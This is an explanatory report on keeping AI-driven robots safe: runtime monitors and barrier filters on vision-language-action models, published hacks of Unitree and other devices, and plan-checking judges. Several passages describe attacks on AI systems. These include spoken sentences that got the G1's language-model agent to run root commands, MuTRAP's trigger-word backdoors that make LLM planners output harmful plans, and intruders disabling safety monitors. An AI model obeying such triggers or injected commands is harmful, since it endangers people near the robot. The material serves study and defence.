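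A safety controller can be as simple as a single manoeuvre. Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a fixed roll and pull, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). For harder jobs, a controller may work well but be too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with checks made while the system runs. In its simulations, groups of F-16 aircraft avoided collisions even though their neural network controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

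### How early the switch must act

For a robot heading towards a wall, the last recoverable moment follows from its stopping distance. Suppose it moves at speed v, takes a reaction time t before its brakes take hold, and then slows at a steady rate a. It covers vt metres during the reaction time. Braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a) metres. The total is

stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a)

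A delivery robot that travels at 2 metres per second, reacts in 0.25 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 1.5 metres to stop: 0.5 metres while it reacts and 1 metre while it brakes. The reaction time must include the wait for the next check, the computation and the delay in the brakes. To stop half a metre from the wall, the robot needs the switch to act 2 metres away. At half the speed, the stopping distance falls to 0.5 metres. On a wet floor that halves the braking rate, it rises to 2.5 metres at full speed, so a switch set for dry floors would act too late.

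Manufacturers give operators rough stopping distances. The manual for the RBQ, a four-legged robot from Rainbow Robotics, advises them to assume a safety stop will take up to about one metre on flat ground, and more on slopes or uneven floors.

A geofence is a boundary on a map that a drone or robot must not cross, and the same sum gives the stopping margin needed inside it. A drone flying at 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, has to begin its stop 15 metres before the line. The calculation uses speed over the ground, so a tailwind makes the distance longer.

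### Slowing down instead of switching

A control barrier function corrects the complex controller's commands gradually instead of replacing them all at once. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the standard theory. The designer chooses a function h of the robot's state that is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The robot may then use only commands that satisfy

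rate of change of h ≥ −αh

In this simple form of the rule, α is a fixed positive number. When h is large, it may shrink quickly, but the permitted rate approaches zero as h does. A system that starts on the safe side therefore never crosses the limit. Some earlier versions of the theory did not let h shrink at all, which is stricter than necessary because a robot could then never approach a wall.

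For a robot that must stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall, h = d − 0.5, where d is its distance from the wall in metres. When the robot approaches at speed v, h shrinks at the same rate, so with α set to 1 per second the rule becomes v ≤ d − 0.5. If the VLA commands an approach at 2 metres per second, the filter reduces the command to 1.5 when the robot is 2 metres from the wall, to 0.5 at 1 metre, and to zero at 0.5 metres. If a gust or a modelling error has left the robot at 0.4 metres, h is −0.1 and the robot must back away at 0.1 metres per second or faster.

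When a robot has several joints and several obstacles to avoid, many commands may satisfy the rule. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the one the controller requested. It passes safe requests through unchanged, so engineers can add it to an existing VLA without retraining.

α has to suit the robot's brakes, because a robot that follows the limit exactly slows at a rate of α times its speed. With α at 1, a robot travelling at 2 metres per second has to start slowing 2.5 metres from the wall, at 2 metres per second squared. On the wet floor its brakes can manage only half that deceleration, so α must fall to 0.5 and the robot must start slowing 4.5 metres from the wall. If α requires harder braking than the robot can manage, the proof doesn't apply to that robot.

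Simplex lets the delivery robot run at full speed until 2 metres and then brakes hard, while the barrier rule on a dry floor starts braking earlier and slows it smoothly. People nearby will probably find the smooth version easier to anticipate. But *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that safety filters can chatter, making rapid corrections back and forth, and it recommends Simplex for devices with little computing power. If designers work out the switching conditions in advance, the check at run time takes very little computation.

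### Force limits and stop buttons

A motor drive can cap a joint's speed or force without a map or camera, regardless of the VLA's output. *Humanoid robots* (Hoffmann, 2024), a set of university lecture slides, lists both speed and separation monitoring and power and force limiting among the ways for people and robots to work together. The first slows or stops the robot as a person approaches, while the second allows contact but keeps it mild. Feng and colleagues note that the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 tabulates how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate. A moving arm's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed removes three quarters of the energy.

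Tech Briefs reports the objection that distance monitoring is a poor fit for humanoids, because it keeps them away from objects and people when their main value lies in physical contact. Force limits suit humanoids better, though a hand too weak to hurt anyone may also be too weak to lift a full crate.

The emergency stop is the limit that most people know. The engineering notes *Robot Safety Standards & Functional Safety* describe three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the motors' power immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts power, and category 2 brings it to a controlled stop but keeps the power on to hold it still. For an arm bolted to the floor, all three usually end in a safe state, meaning one the machine can stay in without hurting anyone.

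A humanoid robot falls over when its power is cut. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that, for machines of about 150 pounds (68 kilograms), the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. RPTU's *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a German university project, explains that locking the joints doesn't help either, because the robot then topples like an upright pendulum. A four-legged robot is easier to stop safely. The stop button on Rainbow Robotics' RBQ heavily damps every joint, so the legs resist movement and don't respond to commands.

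Cutting power is even worse for a drone. A quadcopter that loses power 20 metres up hits the ground about two seconds later at roughly 70 kilometres per hour. Instead, the drone has to hover, land or fly somewhere safer, all of which require working motors, some battery charge and a controller that can still keep it level.

So a humanoid's stop button has to start another controller, one that keeps the robot balanced while bringing it to rest. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls a state stoppable if that controller can reach a safe resting position without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint pushed past its limit. The set of stoppable states is the recoverable region from Simplex, but it is too hard to calculate exactly for a walking body, so a neural network trained in simulation estimates it. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026)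 combines two learned estimates. The robot stops if both indicate that it can, and otherwise goes into a damped fall. Pressing the button in mid-stride may therefore bring the robot down on purpose, so its operator should keep people out of its falling range. The choice between stopping and falling depends on neural networks, so it lacks the advance proof that made Simplex's safety controller trustworthy.

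### Tests on robots driven by VLAs

Since late 2025, several groups have put barrier filters on VLAs. They mostly test on SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO benchmark with obstacles near the target object or in the arm's path. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark and a filter called AEGIS. Before the arm moves, a vision-language model identifies the most dangerous obstacle. A detector finds that object in the image, and the program fits an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around the object's points from depth cameras. The filter then keeps a second ellipsoid, around the gripper, away from the first.

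The AEGIS filter reduced the share of runs in which the VLA π0.5 hit something from 82.9% to 31.1%, and raised task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. Hu and colleagues explain that the unfiltered arm often knocked over obstacles, which then hid the object it needed. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Avoiding an obstacle can also lift the arm to a height that is rare in the VLA's training data, where it may behave erratically and fail to recover.

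AEGIS measures the obstacle's position once and assumes it stays put. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Your Model Already Knows*, using obstacles that slid across the scene in 1.5 seconds. In one suite of tasks, the robot collided in 90.5% of runs with a filter that used only the obstacle's starting position, about as often as with no filter (90.0%). Updating the positions at every step reduced collisions to 30.5%. Their filter tells obstacles from the object the robot should pick up by reading a signal inside the VLA that shows which object the arm is heading for.

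Filters that cover only the gripper also don't stop the rest of the arm from hitting things. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding, and had the lowest collision rate of the four. Leaving the held object out of the calculation raised the collision rate from 8.8% to 23.3%. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) covers the gripper, wrist and forearm, tracks a moving hazard, and runs entirely on a laptop.

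| Filter on π0.5 (simulation) | Obstacles | Collisions, without and with filter | Task success, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Still | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Park and colleagues, average of four suites | Moving | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Still | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
| Agarwal, average of six conditions | Moving and still | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |

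The scenes and scoring rules differ between rows, so the two figures in each row can be compared with each other but not with those in other rows. Agarwal, for example, counts a run as a collision if anything disturbs the hazard by more than a millimetre. If we count only runs in which the robot touched the hazard, collisions fell from 53.9% to 13.2%.

An operator will care most about how often the robot finishes the job without hitting anything. This rate rose from 18.3% to 52.1% for Wilkinson and colleagues, and from 29.4% to 50.4% for Agarwal. About half of all runs still ended with a collision, an unfinished task or both. Many collisions became unfinished tasks instead. With stationary obstacles, the share of Agarwal's runs that hit nothing but failed rose from 1.5% to 21.9% when the filter covered the wrist and forearm. Most operators would accept that trade-off, because someone can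 finish the task later, while a collision can cause permanent damage.

An average also doesn't show how much results vary between scenes. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) builds the constraint into the process by which the VLA generates its movements. Across the eight scenes of one suite, the robot using this method avoided collisions in an average of 84% of runs, compared with 75% for AEGIS. It avoided collisions in every run in two of those scenes, but in only 46% of runs in another, where AEGIS avoided them in 78%.

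Few results come from real robots. On a small physical arm, Agarwal counted contact with the hazard in 11 of 16 runs without the filter and 3 of 16 with it, while completed tasks fell from 13 to 11. Wilkinson and colleagues showed a full-sized arm putting a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball kept getting in its way, but reported no success rate.

### What the guarantee assumes

Hu and colleagues proved that with AEGIS the gripper will never hit the obstacle, provided that the system has picked the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose both it and the gripper. Agarwal's version also requires a stationary hazard, exact measurements, a safe starting position and commands that the filter can correct continuously. The robot hit something in nearly a third of runs, but this does not contradict the theorem, because real robots meet none of these conditions perfectly. For the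 same reason, Agarwal treats the drop in collisions as a measured result rather than a proven one.

A wrong position estimate causes the most obvious failure. Suppose the robot near the wall overestimates its distance by 0.8 metres. When it reaches the wall, the filter still calculates that it is 0.8 metres away and permits 0.3 metres per second, so the robot hits the wall even though every check passes. Smaller errors also weaken the filter. When Agarwal shifted the estimated position of a hazard by 2.5 centimetres, the filter kept 92% of its benefit, and at 5 centimetres it kept 73%. In six of 624 runs, the system guarded the wrong object because the vision-language model had named it wrongly.

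Designers can allow for errors in measured distance by adding a margin. If the error never exceeds 0.3 metres, they can subtract that amount from h as well. The robot may then approach at no more than 1.2 metres per second at 2 metres and 0.2 at 1 metre, and it stops when it measures 0.8 metres to the wall. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to errors in the model of how the machine moves. A margin makes the robot slower and keeps it farther from obstacles, which may leave it no way through a narrow corridor. It also works only if somebody knows how large the error can get. Engineers can measure the limits of errors caused by weather and wear, but an outsider who feeds the robot a false signal can choose an error larger than any margin.

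Sometimes no safe command exists, such as when an obstacle approaches the arm faster than the arm can move. In that case, Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop, while the current version of Agarwal's filter records the event and carries out the VLA's original command. This difference may matter more to an operator than a few points on a benchmark.

The monitor must also keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the decision module and safety controller execute in every control cycle, and a single operating-system fault can stop both. The paper's remedy, restarting the system, helps against a crash, but an intruder who has taken over the computer can switch the monitor off or change its limits. Agarwal's filter runs on the same laptop as the VLA, which is convenient but leaves the filter open to such an attack.

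*S3A* (2012) moves the decision module and safety controller to a separate chip, so malware in the complex controller cannot rewrite them. The decision module monitors both the main computer and the physical machine, and can react before the machine behaves abnormally. Separate hardware protects well against malware, but if the chip reads the same camera or satellite receiver as the VLA, one false signal gives both wrong data. It also does little against somebody who can open the case and rewire the motors.

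Finally, the designer must be able to write the harm as a function h. This is easy for distance, speed and force. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine over a mug and harmful over a hand. A designer could add a rule about hands, and then others for pets, laptops and pans of hot oil, but nobody can list every such case in advance.

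*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) proposes a learned filter to address this problem. The filter takes its limits in words, including limits on the order in which a robot does things. It reduced collisions, but it worked more reliably when it received the exact positions of objects than when it had to infer them from images, and on two tasks the collision rate with images stayed high. Such a filter can cover harms that no formula describes, but it is also a neural network, so the operator has to test it in much the same way as the VLA it is supposed to limit. Similarly, a few lines of code can stop a phone assistant from spending more than 50 euros a day, but no formula can identify the messages its owner would regret sending.

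## How have outsiders taken control of robots and AI devices?

A safety controller protects people only while the operator's software is running the robot. Since 2025, security researchers have repeatedly shown that they could replace that software, or send it commands, without the operator's permission. Most of the public cases concern the Chinese company Unitree Robotics, which makes the four-legged Go1, Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. That doesn't show that other makers' robots are safer. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable (*Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, 2025).

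In many of these cases, the outsider gains root access, an administrator's power to run any program on a computer. On a robot, that usually includes the programs that read the cameras and drive the motors.

### A service the owners didn't know about

Unitree sold the Go1 robot dog with a preinstalled remote-access service and did not tell its customers. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, anyone who found the service's public web interface could see where the robots were. If a robot was online, they could watch through its cameras without logging in. They could also take full control of it if the owner had never changed the default password on its internal computer.

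The researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who reported the service in 2025, confirmed the flaw on each other's robots. They also found that robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been vulnerable at some point. Three basic protections were missing: a login for the web interface, a different password for each robot, and a notice to the owner that the service existed.

Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the management key of an outside company's tunnel service. It said it had shut the service down, its newer models were unaffected, and many robots on the market have something similar. A US congressman called the service intentional, while Makris told Axios that he couldn't tell whether it was deliberate or just sloppy programming. This makes little difference to owners, since strangers could get into their robots either way. Unitree could close this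 security hole itself, without waiting for each owner to install an update.

### Shared keys and Bluetooth

Owners connect later Unitree models to Wi-Fi by sending the robot their password over Bluetooth. In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a flaw in this set-up step, which they called UniPwn, that gave anyone in Bluetooth range root access to the Go2, B2, G1 and H1.

All the robots encrypted their Bluetooth messages with the same keys, which Makris had published in July, so the encryption did not stop outsiders. The robots also did not check whether the network name and password they received contained anything extra, which let an outsider insert commands. According to the US vulnerability database kept by the standards institute NIST, one mistake affected so many models because all of Unitree's robots use firmware derived from the same original code.

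An infected robot could also find and infect other Unitree robots nearby, so a passer-by who got close to one might infect a whole fleet.

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped answering in July. On September 29, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would send them out soon. The researchers had also tried to warn the Nottinghamshire police, who were testing a Go2, but got no reply. In the meantime, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to switch Bluetooth off and connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks.

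### The G1 flaws of August 2026

On August 27, 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to gain root access, this time to the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid. He had spent about three months on the robot, according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026).

An attacker can exploit one of them, the vulnerability CVE-2026-76639, from the network the robot is connected to. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists three weaknesses that the attacker has to combine (*CVE-2026-76639*, 2026). The robot passes messages from the network to its internal systems without requiring a login, stores a key where any program can read it, and doesn't properly check where it puts an uploaded file.

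An attack using the other vulnerability, CVE-2026-76640, starts over Bluetooth. By this time, an outsider needed the target robot's own key to get far. This was more secure than the shared keys of 2025, but Unitree's cloud service undid much of the improvement by giving out the key without checking that the person asking owned the robot.

Either route gives access to the computer that controls the G1's motors, camera and speaker. *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a report in the Russian security magazine Xakep, lists firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 as affected and says Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots. He also showed that one G1 could attack another automatically, but he tested this with only two robots in the same room. Nobody has shown an attack spreading through a large fleet.

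Unitree fixed the ownership check in its cloud in July 2026, before Laflamme published. An outsider now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier, according to Xakep. But INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes the Bluetooth attack as needing neither pairing nor credentials. If that is right, the July fix protects owners less than it seems to.

It is even less clear whether the firmware has been fixed. Xakep reported on September 2 that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems but had not said whether any public version contained them. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not verify a fixed version either. Fakti.bg's *Serious security flaw in humanoid robots could lead to a “machine uprising”* claims that initial updates are already out, but it names no version. An owner should therefore install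 any available update but not assume that it fixes either flaw.

Unitree treated Laflamme better than it had treated Makris and Finisterre, and paid him a $5,000 reward, according to Fakti.bg. But flaws keep turning up in its other robots. In February, Laflamme's *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (2026) described two flaws in the Go2, which he and another researcher had found during seven days with a robot they bought themselves. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists another critical flaw, published on October 24, in Go2 versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4.

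Universal Robots, which makes arms that work next to people, had a similar flaw in 2026 and handled it better. If the operator had switched on a certain network service on the arm's controller, anyone who could reach that service could run commands without logging in. TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'* reports that the company named the software version that fixes the flaw, PolyScope 5.25.1. A factory can therefore find out in a few minutes which of its arms are still exposed, which a G1 owner can't do.

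### What the robot sends home

A robot can send data to outsiders without anyone breaking into it. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, recorded the transmissions of a G1 humanoid robot for ten minutes in September 2025. Every 300 seconds, it sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes to remote servers without notifying the operator. The reports covered the battery, the robot's orientation, the force and temperature in every joint, and which programs were running. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), the full report behind this paper, locates the servers in China and says a related connection can deliver updates and commands to the robot.

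The paper calls the G1 a "trojan horse" for surveillance, which goes further than its evidence. The robot's microphones and cameras feed data into its internal network, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge they could not confirm that any sound or video left it. They also measured about 1 megabit per second on the main connection. A 4.5-kilobyte report every five minutes accounts for less than one eight-thousandth of that, and the paper doesn't show what the rest was. It may have been a short burst or data that nobody has decoded yet.

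The paper is also inconsistent about the G1's security. It describes that security as the most mature the researchers have seen in a commercial robot, and a table lists the G1 as having no hardcoded secrets. Yet the paper's main findings include keys hardcoded in every unit. One caveat is that Alias Robotics develops security software for robots, and the paper concludes by calling for AI-powered defences.

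Unitree's public answer was vague. In the passage that IEEE Spectrum quotes from the company's September statement, Unitree mentions "network-related issues" but not the reports or what they contain.

In a second experiment, the researchers installed CAI, an AI hacking program, on the robot itself. The program mapped the robot's connections and prepared attacks on Unitree's cloud, but the researchers did not carry them out. A security manager should therefore treat a humanoid robot as a computer on the building's network as well as a machine that might hit someone.

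### Control by voice and radio

In the autumn of 2025, Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai of DARKNAVY, a security company based in Singapore and Shanghai, took over a Unitree humanoid robot by talking to it at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai. The robot cost about 100,000 yuan ($14,200), and they exploited a flaw in its built-in AI agent, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025). OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that the hijacked robot then infected another over a short-range wireless link.

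Both accounts are short and second-hand, but DARKNAVY gave more detail in December at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg. The G1 uses ChatGPT to turn spoken requests into actions. heise's *39C3* reports that the researchers found sentences that got the AI to run system commands with root privileges. The robot had no effective barrier between a language model that anyone can talk to and the most powerful account on its computer. Better filtering of what people say to the robot would help, but it would be safer not to give the model root privileges at all.

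They also took over the radio link used by the G1's handheld remote control. The link had no encryption and only very weak authentication, so they could steer a robot they had never touched. Unitree told them it could fix this only in its next generation of hardware, so an update can't fix the G1s people already own.

Qiao (2025) reports in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* that about a minute after Qu began hacking a Unitree humanoid, the light on its head turned from blue to red and it stopped responding to its controller. The robot then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. It took Qu's team, DARKNAVY, an hour to gain control of a four-legged robot from another manufacturer, Deep Robotics.

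These weaknesses exist partly because the robots were originally meant for laboratories. A robotics engineer told Qiao that about 80% of Unitree's four-legged robots went to research, education and consumers in 2024, often with remote login and low-level motor control left open. Researchers need those functions for experiments, but a police force has no use for most of them. Unitree set up a security department in the second half of 2025, while Deep Robotics and another maker, EngineAI, had not done so by that December.

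### Devices in the pocket, on the body and in the garden

An outsider may be able to take control of a handheld assistant without touching it, because much of its work happens on other companies' computers. The Rabbit r1, a pocket assistant released in 2024, relied on outside services for tasks such as turning text into speech. In June 2024, a group of hobbyists called Rabbitude announced that it had found the access keys to several of these services written into Rabbit's source code. According to the group, anyone with the keys could read every answer that any r1 had ever given, change the devices' answers, or disable them. Rabbit replaced the keys and later blamed an employee for leaking them. The leak would have been much less serious if Rabbit had kept the keys out of the code and limited what each one could do.

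The Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton that helps people walk, can do physical harm. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026), a later paper in the same series as the one on the G1, reports 12 serious flaws in it. Anyone in Bluetooth range could connect without authentication and send the device commands, and its command set includes motor control. It also accepted updates without a signature proving who made them. The company's servers exposed owners' email addresses and usage histories, and passwords in its app gave access to a support mailbox with an estimated 3,300 messages.

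The team found signs in the code that an outsider might be able to reverse a motor setting on the wearable device, but did not confirm this with a working attack. Hypershell declined to discuss the flaws with the team, replying that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports".

The same paper covers two household robots. Every Hookii Neomow, a robotic lawnmower, shipped with the same server credentials, and Hookii had left the default administrator password on that server. The researchers could therefore see 267 connected mowers and could send commands to any of them. The HOBOT S7 Pro, a window-cleaning robot, accepted Bluetooth commands from anyone. An outsider up to about 70 metres away could potentially switch off its suction while it was clinging to the glass.

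### A trigger trained into the model

In all these cases, the outsider took over the software around the AI model or talked the model into misbehaving. It is also possible to alter the model itself. A backdoor, in this sense, is a hidden trigger that somebody has trained into a neural network. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input, and then it does what the attacker chose. (Reports about the Go1 use "backdoor" for its remote-access service, which is a different thing.)

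DARKNAVY built something similar with ordinary software. At the Hamburg congress, the team showed a G1 whose modified firmware made it punch a test dummy when it received a code word. An inspector could in principle find the instructions added to that firmware, but a model with a backdoor contains no such instructions, because the trigger is spread across the same numbers as everything else the model has learned.

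In *MuTRAP*, a paper accepted for the IROS 2026 robotics conference, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in task planners, which are language models that turn a request such as "make coffee" into a list of steps for a robot. In the set-up they studied, many robots share one large model on a server, and each robot adds a soft prompt, a small set of trained numbers that adapts the model to that robot's job. The attack corrupted only the soft prompt.

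They did this by training the soft prompt on two sorts of examples at once. They paired ordinary requests with normal plans, and requests containing a trigger word with harmful plans, such as finding a knife, picking it up and cutting a hand. The trained soft prompt then produced either a normal or a harmful plan, depending on whether the trigger word was present.

Al Nahian and colleagues tested seven models with two triggers each. When a trigger was present, the models' plans included 97.3% to 100% of the harmful steps. This measure gives partial credit, so a robot that fetched the knife and then stopped would count as a two-thirds success. But even at 97.3%, at least 91 of every 100 plans must have contained all three steps. Without a trigger, the models scored 99.4% to 100% on a measure of how well they avoided harmful steps.

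A single model can also hold many triggers. With 20 of them, the least effective still scored 98.1%, and unrelated words set off the harmful plan only 1.6% of the time. With older methods of choosing trigger words, that rate was 40.3%, high enough that an owner would soon notice.

Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor. In a household simulator, the average success rate on six everyday tasks was slightly higher after the attack for all five models tested. Success rates on individual tasks changed a lot, in both directions. For example, one model's success at petting a cat fell from 73.8% to 36.9%. But a buyer would need a clean copy of the same planner to see the difference, and even then wouldn't know whether an attack had caused it.

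The team also showed that a real robot could carry out such a plan. When they asked a robot arm on a wheeled base to serve an apple and added a trigger word to the request, it used a toy knife on a toy hand.

To use this kind of backdoor, an attacker must supply the training data or get into the training process, and someone must later include the trigger in a request. Suppliers are therefore the main worry, perhaps working with a passer-by who knows the trigger word. The experiments covered only household tasks and openly available models, and Al Nahian and colleagues don't report finding such a backdoor in any robot on sale.

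### Checking the plan before the robot moves

Limits on speed, force and distance won't stop a robot from throwing away somebody's medicine. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) proposes having a second language model judge the robot's plan instead. Several of its authors also worked on MuTRAP.

The simplest version gives the judge the whole plan and a description of everything in the house. PROTEA removes objects unrelated to the plan from the description, then shows the judge the plan one action at a time while keeping track of what has changed. This is meant to catch harm spread over several steps. For example, a robot might pour bleach into a cup, do a few harmless chores, and then use the same cup to serve coffee.

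The idea was tested by inserting 91 harmful behaviours into ordinary household plans. The table shows the judge's precision (the share of flagged plans that were malicious) and recall (the share of malicious plans it flagged).

| Judge | Whole plan at once: precision | Whole plan at once: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
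| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

For these three models, PROTEA raised more false alarms and caught no more attacks than the simple version, apart from a negligible gain for GPT-OSS-120B. Judging one step at a time led them to flag harmless actions, such as a robot approaching a bin. PROTEA helped three other models that had missed many attacks when judging the whole plan at once, including Phi-4, which had caught only 50.7%. Altaweel and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the method to suit the model.

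The false alarms would matter in daily use. If half of the test plans were malicious, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless plans in the simple version and 28% with PROTEA. At those rates, a robot that does 20 harmless jobs a day would stop unnecessarily less than once a day with the simple version and five or six times a day with PROTEA.

These tests did not use plans generated by MuTRAP. Its knife plan is short and blatant, much like the attacks that judges caught most easily, so a good judge would probably stop it. But an attacker who expected a judge could train the planner to do something subtler. The judges had most trouble with plans that disposed of keys, wallets or phones. The method also depends on a trustworthy judge, so the operator shouldn't get the judge and the planner from the same supplier.

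### Do AI tools make these flaws cheaper to find?

The researchers used the lawnmower, exoskeleton and window cleaner to test CAI, the AI hacking program they had installed on the G1. Starting with only the name of each product, CAI looked for ways in and tested them while people supervised and guided it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that it helped find 38 flaws in about seven hours, and they estimate that experts would have needed 33 hours. They rated 30 of the flaws as critical or high in severity.

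That would make the work nearly five times faster, but the comparison is weak. Alias Robotics develops CAI, and the paper says its times are approximate, not controlled measurements. An independent human team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours. The paper's summary claims finding the flaws would once have taken "months of specialized security research", which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 33 hours.

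Many of the flaws were also simple, such as a device requiring no login. Laflamme's attacks on the G1 were more complicated and took him about three months in 2026. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that AI tools make it easy to find careless mistakes in products that few experts would have examined. That is still bad news for owners of cheap robots, which may have been safe mainly because few people were interested in breaking into them.

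AI may also shorten the time between a flaw's announcement and its misuse. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite research in which language models reproduced working attacks from published vulnerability entries for an average of $2.77 each. Each week that a manufacturer leaves customers unsure which version is safe therefore becomes more dangerous.

Manufacturers can use the same tools before they sell anything, and two or three hours of testing per product would cost very little compared with designing a robot. They may not act on the results, however. The team tried to report its findings to all three companies, but decided not to register the flaws in the public CVE catalogue because it thinks registration does little to get them fixed. That complaint is understandable, but the decision means owners can't look the flaws up there.

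### Demonstrations and crimes

Almost all the attacks described so far were demonstrations, mostly on robots that the researchers owned or had permission to use. OffSeq lists no known exploitation of the October flaw in the Go2. According to TechRadar, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had received no reports of criminals using the Universal Robots flaw when it became public. Xu described to Qiao two accidents that could be mistaken for attacks. An out-of-control robot injured a worker's foot, and a four-legged robot ran into children at a Beijing exhibition. Xu did not attribute either accident to hackers.

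In May 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American homes and shouted racist abuse through the machines' speakers, the Australian broadcaster ABC later reported. The Hookii investigation found that an unidentified computer with a Slovenian internet address had stayed connected to the company's server for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. The researchers did not establish whether it belonged to an intruder or to somebody working for Hookii.

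The lack of other known crimes is only weak evidence that such crimes are rare. People will report a robot that rushes at them, but they may never find out that their robot is sending camera images to a stranger.

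## What protects a device that an attacker can hold?

A thief can take a robot home, open its case and work on it for months, whereas someone who attacks it over Bluetooth has to stay nearby, where somebody may notice.

An attack that rarely works can still succeed if the attacker has enough time to repeat it. Suppose an attack on a lock works once in 10,000 attempts, and each attempt takes a second. A passer-by with one minute has a 0.6% chance of success, while a thief who leaves the equipment running will get in after about three hours on average.

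An attacker may also have several copies of the device, captured or bought. They can ruin one by cutting open its chips and use what they learn on the others. A manufacturer should therefore assume that a determined attacker will eventually break into one device, and make sure that this doesn't give the attacker access to the rest. This requires giving every device its own keys, which Unitree failed to do with the Bluetooth keys of its 2025 models.

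### Checking the software as it starts

The defences begin with a root of trust, a small piece of hardware that the designers assume is correct. It usually consists of start-up code that the factory fixes permanently in the processor and a fingerprint of the manufacturer's public key. In secure boot, this code checks the next program before running it, and each program then does the same for the one after it.

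Each check uses a hash and a signature. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if any part of the file does. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, even though the stored words differ by only one bit. The manufacturer signs the correct hash with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one.

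Suppose a thief changes one byte in a delivery robot's control program, raising its top speed from 2 metres per second to 8. With the brakes and reaction time from the earlier example, the robot would need 18 metres to stop instead of 1.5. When it next starts, the following happens:

1. The start-up code hashes the manufacturer's public key and compares the result with the fingerprint in the chip. They match.
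2. The start-up code checks the bootloader, a small program that loads the operating system. Its hash matches the signed one, so it runs.
3. The bootloader checks the operating system in the same way and starts it.
4. The operating system hashes the control program. Because of the changed byte, the result doesn't match the hash that the manufacturer signed. The program doesn't start, and the motors stay off.

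The thief could replace the signed hash with a new one, but they can't sign it. If they swap in their own public key, the check in step 1 fails. If they remove the check from the operating system, the bootloader detects the change. These protections all depend on the start-up code, which nobody can rewrite.

Many devices stop checking too early. The chain that Feng and colleagues describe ends with the core of the operating system, but they point out that a VLA's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, usually load later and need a separate check. Secure boot also accepts bad software if the manufacturer signed it. Most published robot flaws were in the manufacturers' own programs, which would have passed all four steps.

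### Old versions, debug ports and stored data

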